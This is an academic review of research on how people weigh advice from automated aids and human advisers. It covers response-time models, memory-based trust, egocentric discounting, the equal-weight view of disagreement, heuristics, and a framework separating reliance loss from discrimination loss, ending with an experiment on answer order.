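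Participants responded 90 milliseconds more slowly to AI advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds more slowly in the second. To find out why, the researchers used a model in which people gather evidence for each response until they have enough to choose. In this model, people may respond slowly because evidence builds up slowly, as it might if they thought the advice was unreliable, or because they require more evidence. Evidence built up at about the same rate for both advisers, but participants generally required more of it when the advice came from AI. The researchers concluded that people were more cautious about AI advice but did not see it as less reliable.

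This caution had little effect on the final choice. In the first experiment, people agreed with AI and human advice equally often. In the second, the clearest difference was on images without a fracture, where people agreed with 88% of correct AI advice and 92% of correct advice from radiologists. The evidence for caution was weaker in the second experiment, and the researchers inferred perceived reliability from response times instead of asking people about it. If they are right, relative trust is an incomplete explanation, because two people with identical estimates of reliability could want different amounts of evidence before acting on advice.

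### When reliability estimates depend on memory

The most serious objection to this view is that people's estimates of reliability may themselves depend on what comes to mind. Reliability is a frequency, so someone who judges an aid by the successes and failures they recall is using availability in Tversky and Kahneman's original sense. Ease of recall would then affect the choice by changing how much the person trusts the aid, and the reliability and availability accounts would overlap.

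Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a model that works this way. It stores each experience with an aid as a memory of the situation, the choice and the result. A memory is easier to recall if the experience was recent or frequent:

ease of recall = log(sum of t^−0.5 over all occurrences) + random noise

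where t is the time since each occurrence. To predict what an aid will do next, the model averages past results, giving more weight to memories that are easier to recall and that resemble the current situation.

The order of an aid's successes and failures can change which source a person follows. As a simplified example, suppose an aid was right in seven of its last ten cases, all equally similar to the current one, and the memory of each case has a weight of t^−0.5, where t is its age in trials. The aid's estimated reliability is 80% if the three failures were the oldest cases and 55% if they were the most recent. A person who believes they are right 65% of the time would follow the aid after the first history and themselves after the second, although the aid was right 70% of the time in both.

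Lebiere and colleagues based the model on an earlier experiment in which 16 people searched aerial images for a red circle. Participants could ask for a hint from an automated assistant, which answered immediately and was right 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. Four displays gave different information about when the assistant was likely to be right. Across these displays, participants' average ratings of the assistant's reliability ranged from 74% to 82%, and the model's estimates ranged from 77% to 81%. The match is encouraging, but the researchers developed the model with these data, and simpler explanations might fit them too.

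They then simulated extra failures, which no human participants experienced. When these were spread evenly over the session, the model chose the commander in 27% to 40% of trials, depending on the display. When a similar number fell in the first third, this rose to 34% to 49%. A likely reason is the loop that Gao and Lee described, in which avoiding the assistant early leaves fewer chances to store new successes. Recency alone would have the opposite effect, since early failures have the longest to fade.

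The model's final estimates of the assistant's reliability didn't reflect this loss of trust. For three of the four displays, they were higher after early failures than after evenly spread ones. The model chooses between assistants by expected search time, not by this overall estimate, and the early failures were long past by the end of the session. A rating that people give once, after their last trial, could be an equally poor measure of what they believed when they made their choices.

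Memories of past results affect a choice by changing how reliable a person thinks each source is, so measuring relative trust just before each choice should capture their influence. Any effect of order that remains among people with the same relative trust must have another cause.

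## The view that people are right to favour their own opinion

On the reliability view, someone who thinks an adviser is exactly as reliable as they are has no reason to prefer either opinion. In experiments with numerical estimates, people in roughly this position stay much closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving more weight to one's own opinion, and less to advice, than their reliability warrants.

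Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much people favour their own opinion by asking students for the dates of historical events, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise. In one study, 25 students moved 29% of the way towards the advice. The researchers attributed this to people having better access to their own reasons than to an adviser's, an explanation van Maanen later adopted. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

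Yaniv repeated the experiment in 2004 with 30 students and 15 questions, paying a bonus for accuracy. A student who thought the Suez Canal opened in 1905, for example, might learn that someone else had said 1830. Moving halfway would give about 1868, close to the correct answer of 1869. On average, students gave the advice a weight of only 0.27, which would put the revised answer at 1885. Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice less than half the weight, although the advisers' estimates were slightly more accurate than their own.

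### How much weight advice deserves

When two people are equally able, or nobody knows who is better, the correct strategy is to average their estimates, according to *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015). More generally, if their errors are unrelated and neither person consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight depends on the typical size of each person's errors:

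best weight of advice = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

If the adviser's errors are typically the same size as one's own, the right weight to give the adviser's opinion is 0.5. A weight of 0.27 would be right if the adviser's errors were typically 64% larger.

Discounting a single adviser's opinion reduces accuracy less than this gap suggests. If two people are equally accurate, moving halfway towards the other's estimate reduces the typical error by 29%, and moving 27% of the way still reduces it by 22%. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight in his data would have been 0.44, but raising every student's weight by 0.17 to reach that average would have improved accuracy by only 3% to 6%.

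Two of his findings suggest that people draw on real knowledge when they discount advice. The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In another study, a computer created advice by adding years to each person's estimate or subtracting years from it, and people gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth. But Yaniv offers people's access to their own reasons as an explanation of a bias. That access would justify the extra weight people give their own opinions only if their reasons were good enough.

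### Misleading people about which opinion is theirs

People normally know what they think and why, so it is hard to tell whether they favour an opinion for its reasons or because it is theirs. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) separated these two explanations by deceiving people about what they had said.

In four online experiments, participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each answer again beside one from another participant and could revise it. On one or two questions, they saw their own answer labelled as someone else's and a different answer labelled as their own. In the first experiment, someone who had said 72 years for Brazil would read that they had said 67 and that another person had said 72.

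People who weigh answers by the reasons they can find for them should prefer 72, since they had come up with it themselves minutes earlier. On ordinary questions, they moved 23% of the way towards the advice, leaving 77% of the weight on their own answer. On the switched question, the supposed advice was really their own earlier answer, so if reasons fully explained this preference, they should have moved about 77% of the way towards it, but they moved 39%.

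| Experiment | Answer falsely described as the participant's own | Weight of advice on switched questions | Weight of advice on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An arbitrary number | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Their answer about another country | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 3 | The same, with both numbers lowered by one | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 4 | As in experiment 3, but answering as fast as possible | 0.22 | 0.16 |

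The figures exclude the 16% to 32% of participants in each experiment who said afterwards they had noticed a switch. The rest consistently leaned towards whichever answer they believed was theirs. Anchoring on their first number can't explain this, because it would have drawn them towards the supposed advice.

Perhaps people invent reasons for an answer once they believe it is theirs. If so, they should discount advice less when they have no time to think, but in the fourth experiment they discounted it just as much. This test was weak because it had only 37 usable participants, and telling people to hurry shortened their average response only from 6.3 seconds to 5.4.

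People might also favour their own answers because they overrate their ability. Trouche and colleagues found no relation between participants' accuracy and how much they discounted advice, but didn't ask participants to rate their own ability. Soll and Mannes (2011) collected such ratings in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*. Their participants overrated themselves, but this didn't account for all of the discounting. Removing the information that participants had used for their first estimates didn't reduce it.

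Trouche and colleagues conclude that people have an evolved tendency, which they call vigilant conservatism, to discount what others tell them. Other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly, so it is safer to doubt an opinion that conflicts with one's beliefs unless there is evidence that the adviser is competent and honest, or a good argument for the advice.

The case for this conclusion rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, since none of the four experiments varied the adviser's interests. Jaquiery's *Context of advice* cites two studies in which people gave less weight to advisers with a conflict of interest, although in one, anxious participants did not. These findings fit the theory, but reacting to a known conflict of interest is different from discounting everyone's advice by default.

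### What repetition adds to the availability account

The same experiments offer some support for the availability account. People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment, the supposed advice was a number the participant had already produced, while the answer attributed to them was new. In the second, they had produced both numbers before, and the weight of advice fell from 0.39 to 0.26. A familiar number apparently influenced people more, even when they thought it was someone else's.

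The size of this effect is uncertain. The second experiment swapped answers about Japan and Russia, which may have put the two numbers further apart, and Yaniv found that knowledgeable people give distant advice less weight. In the third experiment, where neither number was an exact repeat, the weight did not differ significantly from that in the first.

Familiarity also leaves much of the preference unexplained. When both numbers were familiar and both were on the screen, people still moved only about a quarter of the way towards the one they thought was someone else's. The self-reliance heuristic could explain this, because it only requires people to believe that an answer is their own. Trouche and colleagues doubt that participants were lazy, because the participants' estimates were off by only eight years on average. But people can think carefully about a first answer and still give little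 thought to whether to revise it.

### Doing better without an opinion

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people who had their own reasons for an opinion did worse with advice than people who had none. If those reasons deserved extra weight, the people who had them should have done at least as well.

In the first of three studies, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half knew what each food was, gave an estimate and then saw five estimates from other people. The other half saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they couldn't form an opinion beforehand. The students who knew the food were off by an average of 76 calories, and those who didn't by 66. Averaging the six estimates would have reduced the error to 55.

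Students who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions to draw on, but were about as accurate as the average of two opinions chosen at random. In the second study, nobody gave a first estimate, and the students who knew the food were still less accurate by the same margin, so writing down a first estimate did not cause the difference.

In the third study, students estimated the calories in an unnamed food from five other people's estimates, then learned what the food was and could use their own knowledge to revise. They changed about 80% of their estimates. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their average error went from 64 calories to 66, which was not a significant change.

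This counts against the view that people are right to favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it. These students had reasons that their advisers couldn't share, and relying on those reasons led them to waste better information. Similarly, Soll and Mannes found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though both groups received identical feedback about accuracy.

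The result has two limits. The students and their advisers came from similar backgrounds, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that a person with greater expertise should give their own opinion more weight. The students also had at least five advisers. If six opinions are equally good, each should get a sixth of the weight, so favouring one's own wastes far more information than it would with one adviser. Someone using a single aid is closer to the position of the students in Yaniv's study of dates, who lost little by discounting advice.

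### When discounting advice pays

The advisers in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. *Decision-making for a social world* argues that outside the laboratory, people's own minds work for their benefit, while others may try to deceive them. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that they live in a world where trusting too much can be very harmful.

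To find out when discounting would pay, Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, simulated a population of 1,000 agents. Each made 60 decisions by combining its own estimate with another agent's, using a fixed weight for its own. The more accurate agents were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited this weight with occasional small changes. When advice was honest and as good as an agent's own estimate, the average weight on one's own opinion eventually settled at 0.5. Over 100 generations, it rose above 0.5 in three situations:

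- Advisers occasionally gave extremely misleading answers.
- Advice was less accurate than the agent's own estimates.
- Advisers were honest and equally able, but some expressed more confidence than others for the same evidence, and the agents receiving the advice could misread it.

Jaquiery reports that simulated agents put 70% to 80% of the weight on their own opinion, as people often do in experiments, when less than 1% of advice was misleading or when advice was about 30% noisier than their own estimates. Both figures look too low to justify that much weight. By the earlier formula, if advice has errors 30% larger than one's own, one's own opinion should get 63% of the weight. The misleading answers were off by nearly four times the usual error, so roughly one piece of advice in seven would have to be misleading to justify putting 75% of the weight on oneself. The simulations are therefore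 better evidence that these conditions favour discounting advice than of how much they favour it.

The agents also received no feedback and couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones. Discounting all advice may be the best policy for them, but a person who knows how reliable an adviser is can do better.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers similarly ask whether two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it should each become less sure when they reach opposite conclusions. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, explain that this is difficult because each person knows only their own thoughts. The two opinions therefore have equal standing to an outsider, but not to the people who hold them.

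Adam Elga defended the equal-weight view in his 2007 paper *Reflection and Disagreement*. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging close finishes watch a horse race. One thinks Horse A won, and the other thinks Horse B did. Before the race, each would have said that they were equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Elga argues that the disagreement alone gives neither a reason to change this estimate, so each should now give both horses a 50% chance of having won. If one friend had a worse view of the finish, they could give that friend's opinion less weight.

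His argument is easiest to see over many disagreements. Suppose both friends are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 questions in every 100, and each will be right on 16 of those. If one of them treats every disagreement as the other's mistake, she will conclude, without checking any answers, that she is always right and her friend is right only 68% of the time. Favouring herself only slightly would lead to a smaller error of the same kind.

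David Enoch replied in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that people can't treat themselves as just another instrument. The woman can treat her friend's opinion like a thermometer reading, as evidence that is only as good as its source. But she decides whether Horse A won by thinking about what she saw, not by consulting her own belief as a second reading. If she is convinced that A won, she thinks her friend has made a mistake, and this is some reason to trust her friend less on this occasion. Enoch still thinks the disagreement should make her less confident. In his view, what matters to her is that the evidence seems to support her opinion, and the opinion deserves no extra weight for being hers.

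Enoch's argument therefore can't justify the preference found in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues. Participants favoured numbers they had never given for that question, because those numbers appeared on the screen labelled as theirs.

### When the adviser is a machine with a known record

Some of these arguments are weaker when the adviser is an aid whose reliability is known from independent tests. An aid doesn't compete with its user for a promotion, although the company that sells it may have its own interests. Even under the theory of vigilant conservatism, evidence of competence should overcome the initial caution. A test record also gives users the information that Jaquiery's agents lacked. Users may still misread the aid's confidence unless the record includes how often the aid is right when it reports 90% confidence.

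People don't seem to be consistently cautious about advice from machines. Jaquiery's review describes a 2009 study by Önkal and colleagues in which people gave identical stock forecasts less weight when they were attributed to a statistical model than when they were attributed to a human expert. But in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants paid the most for stock forecasts from algorithms and relied on them as heavily as on those from experts, although the algorithms were no more accurate.

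Elga's approach is easier to apply to an aid with a known record, because nobody has to guess whether it is as reliable as the person using it. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of wrist X-rays correctly and an aid classifies 90% correctly, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, the aid is right 69% of the time. The doctor may be convinced that the wrist is intact, as Enoch points out, but she was probably also convinced in many of the cases she got wrong, and her 80% record already counts those mistakes.

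Her access to her own reasons can still matter, because a record is an average over many cases and she may know something unusual about this one. Suppose the patient broke the same wrist years ago, and the aid is right on only 60% of such X-rays while she is still right on 80%. When they disagree on these X-rays, the aid is right only 27% of the time, so she should keep her answer. A general feeling that she knows more than the aid, like the confidence students gained from learning a food's name, would not justify keeping it.

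## The view that following the more available opinion usually serves people well

The doctor in the last example has to know her own record, the aid's record and how both change for unusual patients. People rarely have this information, and collecting it would take too long for most decisions. Defenders of mental shortcuts argue that people can often do well without it. If people answer quickly when they are likely to be right and slowly when they are likely to be wrong, they will usually choose the better source by keeping their quick answers and taking the aid's advice on the rest.

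### Shortcuts that suit their environment

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can make people more accurate as well as save time, although psychologists have often assumed that heuristics trade accuracy for speed. Whether a heuristic improves accuracy depends on the environment, and research on ecological rationality examines which environments suit a heuristic and why.

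A well-known example is the recognition heuristic, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) analysed mathematically and tested in experiments. Someone using it who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that this city is larger. Suppose a person compares random pairs from a list of 100 cities. When they recognise only one city, it is the larger one 80% of the time. When they recognise both, their other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time, and when they recognise neither, they guess. A person who recognises all 100 cities is then right 60% of the time, while one who recognises only 50 is right about 68% of the time, because they can rely on recognition in about half of the pairs.

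*The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) reviews ten years of research and reports that many people use this heuristic consistently, even when other cues contradict it. People also use it more where recognition is a better guide.

Recognition is a good guide to a city's size because people hear about large cities more often. Ease of recall would be a good guide to whether a person or an aid is right only if people found the questions they get right easier to answer than the ones they get wrong.

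In *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*, Korteling, Brouwer and Toet (2018) explain that people develop good heuristics only if their environment is fairly stable and gives them varied experience and adequate feedback. Radiologists who must wait years to learn about a missed cancer don't get this feedback. Korteling and colleagues also object that it is hard to predict when a problem will differ enough from a person's usual environment to mislead them. Without such predictions, the theory could attribute every success to a good match between heuristic and environment, and every failure to a bad one.

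### Staying close to a first answer to save time

A second defence accepts that shortcuts cause errors and argues that avoiding these errors would often cost more than it is worth. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, defines the best strategy as the one with the highest value of:

expected reward − (value of a unit of time × expected time taken)

Suppose a doctor who disagrees with an aid will be right 63% of the time if she simply follows it, and 80% of the time if she spends two minutes re-examining the X-ray. Re-examining adds 17 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than about 12 minutes of her time. A patient with a broken wrist would probably think it is worth more than that. A shortcut can therefore be a good use of the doctor's effort and still be bad for the patient, who is harmed by her mistakes.

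*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) applies this reasoning to anchoring. In its model, a person starts from an initial value and repeatedly considers small changes to it, and is more likely to accept changes that make the estimate more plausible. After enough changes, the starting value no longer affects the estimate. But each change takes time, so it is usually best to stop after a few, which leaves the estimate too close to the starting value.

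The starting value also tends to be more useful in daily life than in experiments, where it may be an uninformative number from a wheel of fortune. If someone asks whether a house is worth more or less than £300,000, it is reasonable to assume they chose that figure for a reason. An aid's answer is a similar clue, since the aid was built to answer the question.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust their starting estimate less when they lose points for taking time. Participants predicted when a bus passenger would leave a stop, given the timetable, examples of past departures and the time the passenger reached the stop. In some rounds they lost 10 points for each unit of error, in some 30 points for each second they took, and in others points for both or neither. The analysis covers 24 people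 who chose their own starting value and 43 who first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time.

| What cost points | Movement from own starting value to the correct answer | Movement from a given starting value to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

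People adjusted further from their starting value when errors were heavily penalized and less far when time was, whichever starting value they had. The percentages themselves are harder to interpret because departure times were partly random. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the actual times, and so would have appeared to move only part of the way. But this can't explain the differences between the rows, which support the idea that people decide how much to adjust partly by considering the penalties for error and for time.

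The same model can describe a choice between two options. *Pause before action* applies it to judging whether more than half of the squares in a grid are black. A simulated person makes a first estimate of the percentage, adjusts it in small steps, and keeps their first answer if they stop before the estimate crosses 50%.

Lieder also defends availability. When people have time to imagine only a few outcomes of a decision, he calculates, they do best if extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants:

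tendency to imagine an outcome ∝ its probability × how far its value is from the average

In one experiment, the more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency. A doctor might similarly recall an aid's one disastrous mistake before its many routine successes. This could help her decide when to be careful, but it would also make her underestimate the aid's reliability.

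People can learn to use their effort better. In Lieder's experiments, people learned to think more if they had begun by thinking too little, and less if they had begun by thinking too much. Still, when choosing among several gambles, people made at most 88% of the best possible use of their time and effort.

### Who is right in a disagreement

Both defences depend on how good the easier opinion is, which can be calculated for a person and an aid. Let p be the person's reliability and q the aid's. If a question has two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. If their errors are unrelated, the person alone is right in p(1 − q) of all cases and the aid alone in q(1 − p). Therefore:

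P(person is right, given a disagreement) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%. In every 100 cases, only the person is right in 14 and only the aid in 24. They disagree in these 38 cases, and the person is right in about 37% of them. The aid is 10 percentage points more accurate than the person overall, and 26 points more accurate when they disagree.

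If the person and the aid tend to make mistakes on the same cases, the aid's advantage when they disagree grows. They disagree less often, but the aid must still be right alone in 10 more cases than the person, because the cases they both get right add equally to their scores. If they disagree in only 20 cases, the person is right in 5 and the aid in 15, so the person's share falls to 25%.

The formula also works for a single case if p is the chance that the person's answer to that case is correct. Jaeger, Lauris and colleagues (2011), in *The costs and benefits of memory conformity*, give the example of someone who is 60% sure they have seen a word before, and whose adviser, who is right 75% of the time, disagrees. The person's chance of being right is then one in three, so they should change their answer. If they had been 80% sure, the chance would be 57%, and they should keep it. If people's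 confidence is accurate, they should keep their own answer when that confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

### When the shortcut beats both sources

Suppose that on every kind of case the person is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%. The person should then follow the aid whenever the two disagree, and no shortcut could do better. Using both sources helps only if each is more reliable than the other on some cases.

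Suppose someone uses their own answer when it comes to mind more easily and the aid's answer otherwise. If s is the share of cases in which their own answer is more available, their score is:

score = s × (own reliability in those cases) + (1 − s) × (aid's reliability in the rest)

Always following the aid gives the same score as the shortcut in the second group of cases, so the shortcut beats the aid overall only if the person is more reliable than the aid in the first group. Likewise, it beats the person's own judgment only if the aid is more reliable in the second group. This holds even if the two sources' errors are related. It also answers Korteling's objection in principle, because researchers can measure both sources' reliability in each group before predicting whether the shortcut will work.

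Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The person gets 95% of the easy cases right and 55% of the hard ones, while the aid gets 70% of each kind.

| How the person chooses | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses their own answer | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Always uses the aid's answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Own answer is more available in easy cases, the aid's in hard ones | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
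| Chance determines which answer is more available | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Own answer is more available in hard cases, the aid's in easy ones | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |

Following the more available opinion can beat both sources by a wide margin or do worse than either, depending on when each opinion comes to mind. If the better source is as likely to be more available in easy cases as in hard ones, that likelihood must exceed 62.5% for this shortcut to beat the person's own judgment, so a weak link between availability and accuracy isn't enough.

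The order in which the person and the aid answer can't create this link. A person who answers first and always keeps their own answer will score 75%, and one who always copies an aid that answers first will score 70%. To reach 82.5%, they must choose whose answer to follow based on the difficulty of each case.

The more available opinion could come from the worse source if some hard cases look easy. A doctor might immediately take a thin crack for a harmless line that she sees every day, and so be unlikely to consult the aid when she needed it. People make a similar mistake when they conclude that more words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K come to mind more easily.

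### Asking for help on hard cases

The worked example closely resembles an experiment in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022). Students judged whether some dots on a screen were moving left or right while other dots moved in other directions. Without help, they typically got about 95% of easy trials and 52% of hard ones right. The aid was right 70% of the time on both kinds of trial, and the researchers told the students this.

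In one version, 162 students could request the aid's answer by pressing a key and waiting one second. They requested it on 8% of easy trials. On hard trials, students who had practised on hard examples requested it 40% of the time, and those who hadn't, 30%. During training without the aid, students got about 94% of easy trials and 53% of hard ones right, an average of 73.5%. With the aid available, they got 95% and 61% right, an average of 78%. Perfect use of the aid would have raised the average to about 82.5%, so students achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

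On easy trials, students were right 83% of the time when they requested advice and 95% of the time when they didn't. They may have asked on the easy trials they found hardest, so this difference doesn't prove that the advice hurt them.

The students would have done better if they had asked for advice more often. In another version, the researchers told some of the 65 participants that they could get 70% of the hard trials right and finish sooner by using the aid on all of them. These students requested advice on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Saving effort doesn't easily explain their reluctance, since accepting the advice would have been easier than studying the dots. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to improve, and several students said they wanted to compete with the aid.

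Students also used advice selectively when it appeared automatically, at the same time as the image they had to classify. Some classified dots and others classified mammograms. On easy trials, they were right about 90% of the time, so they must have rejected most of the wrong advice. On hard trials, the advice raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for mammograms and 4 for dots, but only to about 60%. These results count against a simple version of the automation-reliance heuristic, in which people adopt whatever answer is already in front of them. However, the easy trials took little thought, so students may have formed their own opinion almost as soon as they saw the advice.

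Liang and colleagues can't show whether students relied on how easily an answer came to mind or compared their own reliability with the aid's for each kind of trial. Students were more accurate when answers came easily in this task, so either method would lead them to request help on hard trials.

A related experiment with moving dots, *Is it auto or manual?*, hints that people don't compare reliability separately for each kind of trial. When the aid's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, people requested more advice on easy trials, even though they could get about 95% of these right alone. Perhaps the better aid seemed more worth consulting in general. People may also have been testing it, since easy trials are where they can tell whether an aid is right.

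Choosing between sources case by case isn't an advantage when one source is almost always better. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues showed people students' report cards and gave them a rule for judging who was on the honours roll. The rule was right 70% of the time, and the researchers told some participants that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it. In a 1999 study by Ridderikhoff and van Herk, an aid produced the correct diagnosis in 96% of cases from the information doctors entered, but most doctors rarely changed their own conclusions. Their own diagnoses may have come to mind easily, but this was a poor reason to keep them.

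### Following a source that is usually wrong

The shortcut also works only if the aid is better than the person in cases where the person is unsure. Jaeger and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know whether this is true. Students studied a list of words, then saw these words mixed with new ones and judged whether each had been on the list. Before many of the words, they saw answers that they believed came from two earlier students. The researchers had invented both sources, and never told participants how reliable the sources were or whether the participants' own answers were correct.

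In the first experiment, one source was right 75% of the time and the other was random, right 50% of the time. The 21 participants followed both to a similar extent. They judged about 72% of words correctly without a cue, 77% with a cue from the reliable source and 73% with a cue from the random source, so following random advice did not lower their accuracy.

Jaeger and colleagues explain this result by what they call low-confidence outsourcing, in which people use outside advice mainly when they are unsure. Without cues, participants' least confident answers were right only 58% of the time, so replacing them with advice that is right 75% of the time clearly raises accuracy, while replacing them with coin flips lowers it only slightly. The researchers calculated that applying this strategy to participants' uncued results would raise accuracy by about 4 percentage points with the reliable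 source and lower it by about 1 with the random one. The actual changes were close to these, although the researchers inferred the strategy from the overall pattern and didn't observe it on individual words.

The second experiment replaced the random source with one that was right only 25% of the time. Participants could have done as well by reversing its answers as by following the reliable source, but only 5 of the 34 leaned against its answers. The rest generally leaned towards them, though less than towards the reliable source's. They were right on about 69% of words with its advice and 71% without any, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence is clearer that they did worse with its advice than with the reliable source's.

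Afterwards, 73% of participants correctly identified the more reliable source. They had noticed that one was worse without realising they should do the opposite of what it recommended. This is understandable, since they got no feedback and few real advisers are wrong three times out of four.

An aid that is reliable overall can still be wrong most of the time on a rare kind of case. If a user is also unsure about these cases, low-confidence outsourcing will lead them to follow the aid when they shouldn't. Their doubt is a sign that their own answer may be wrong, but they can't tell from it whether the aid's answer is better.

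### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* shows how to calculate how much accuracy people lose by following an aid too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

The calculation starts with the rational baseline, which is the score of the better of the two sources used alone. It then compares this with the rational benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each source is to be right given that information. No real person choosing between the same two answers can be expected to beat the benchmark. In the worked example, the baseline is 75%, and the benchmark is 82.5% if the ideal decision-maker can tell only whether a case is easy or hard.

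The next step is to calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who follows the aid as often as the real person does, but in the disagreements where following it helps most. The difference between the benchmark and this limited score is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the aid too often or too rarely. The difference between the limited score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following the aid in the wrong cases.

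If their errors are unrelated, the person and the aid in the worked example will disagree on 16 easy cases and 24 hard ones in every 100. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid in the 24 hard disagreements, or 60% of the total, and scores 82.5%. A person who chooses at random follows it in 20 of the 40 and scores 72.5%. They could have scored 81.25% by following it in 20 of the hard disagreements and none of the easy ones. Their reliance loss is therefore 1.25 percentage points and their discrimination loss is 8.75.

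| How the person chooses | Disagreements in which they follow the aid | Score | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability matches ease | 60% | 82.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Always uses their own answer | 0% | 75% | 7.5 | 0 |
| Availability depends on chance | 50% | 72.5% | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Always uses the aid's answer | 100% | 70% | 12.5 | 0 |
| Availability runs the wrong way | 40% | 62.5% | 2.5 | 17.5 |

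The person who relies on chance switches at a rate only 10 percentage points from the ideal, but scores lower than someone who never follows the aid.

The researchers applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The aid was so much better than they were that the benchmark was only slightly higher than the aid's score, which left almost nothing to gain from using both sources.

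In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and an aid that was about as accurate as they were. People with the aid did better than either source alone, but gained only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the aid somewhat too often, which reduced their accuracy only a little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

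The size of this loss is uncertain because the researchers estimated the benchmark from the same answers they were evaluating, which tends to make the ideal decision-maker look too good. But they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that grouped similar cases.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and either answered before seeing the aid's prediction or saw it from the start. Answering first reduced the reliance loss, bringing people's overall reliance closer to the ideal. But it slightly increased the discrimination loss, so people became no better at recognising when the aid was right.

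## An experiment that set availability against trust

If van Maanen is right that ease of recall matters as well as trust, people who answer before seeing advice should follow it less often than equally trusting people who see it first. He tested this prediction with van Dongen and de Koning on 79 students, in the chapter of his thesis that sets out the account.

### Guessing the next number

Each student predicted whether 1, 2 or 3 would come next in a sequence. The sequence repeated the pattern 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but the researchers had randomly changed 10 of every 100 numbers, so someone who worked out the whole pattern would be right only about 90% of the time. The students saw the correct number after every trial.

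An aid made its own prediction each time. The students read that a software company wanted to evaluate the aid before using it on naval ships, and that both the aid and people were right about 70% of the time. The researchers gave them these accuracy figures so that they wouldn't expect the aid to be nearly perfect. The aid was in fact right on about 70% of trials, and its mistakes came at random, so nothing about a trial indicated whether the advice was good.

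Forty students made a prediction, saw the aid's, and then gave a final answer (human-first). The other 39 saw the aid's prediction before giving a single answer (aid-first). After 40 practice trials, everyone completed two blocks of 100 trials each. At the end of each block, they rated their own reliability and the aid's from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They also rated how understandable their own decision making and the aid's were, how responsible they felt for the results, and what had caused each source's mistakes.

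The researchers wanted the two sources to be about equally good, so that choosing between them would be difficult. But the human-first students were much worse than the aid. Their first predictions were right only about 52.5% of the time, an estimate based on their ratings of themselves and the average error in those ratings.

### Did the order matter?

| | Human-first | Aid-first |
|---|---|---|
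| Agreement rate, all students | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| Agreement rate, students who trusted themselves more than the aid | 68% | 72% |
| Average rating of own reliability | 48.5% | 63.1% |
| Average rating of the aid's reliability | 63.1% | 67.2% |

Overall, the order made no difference to how often students agreed with the aid. The published test implies a margin of error of three to five points, so a large overall effect of order is unlikely in this task.

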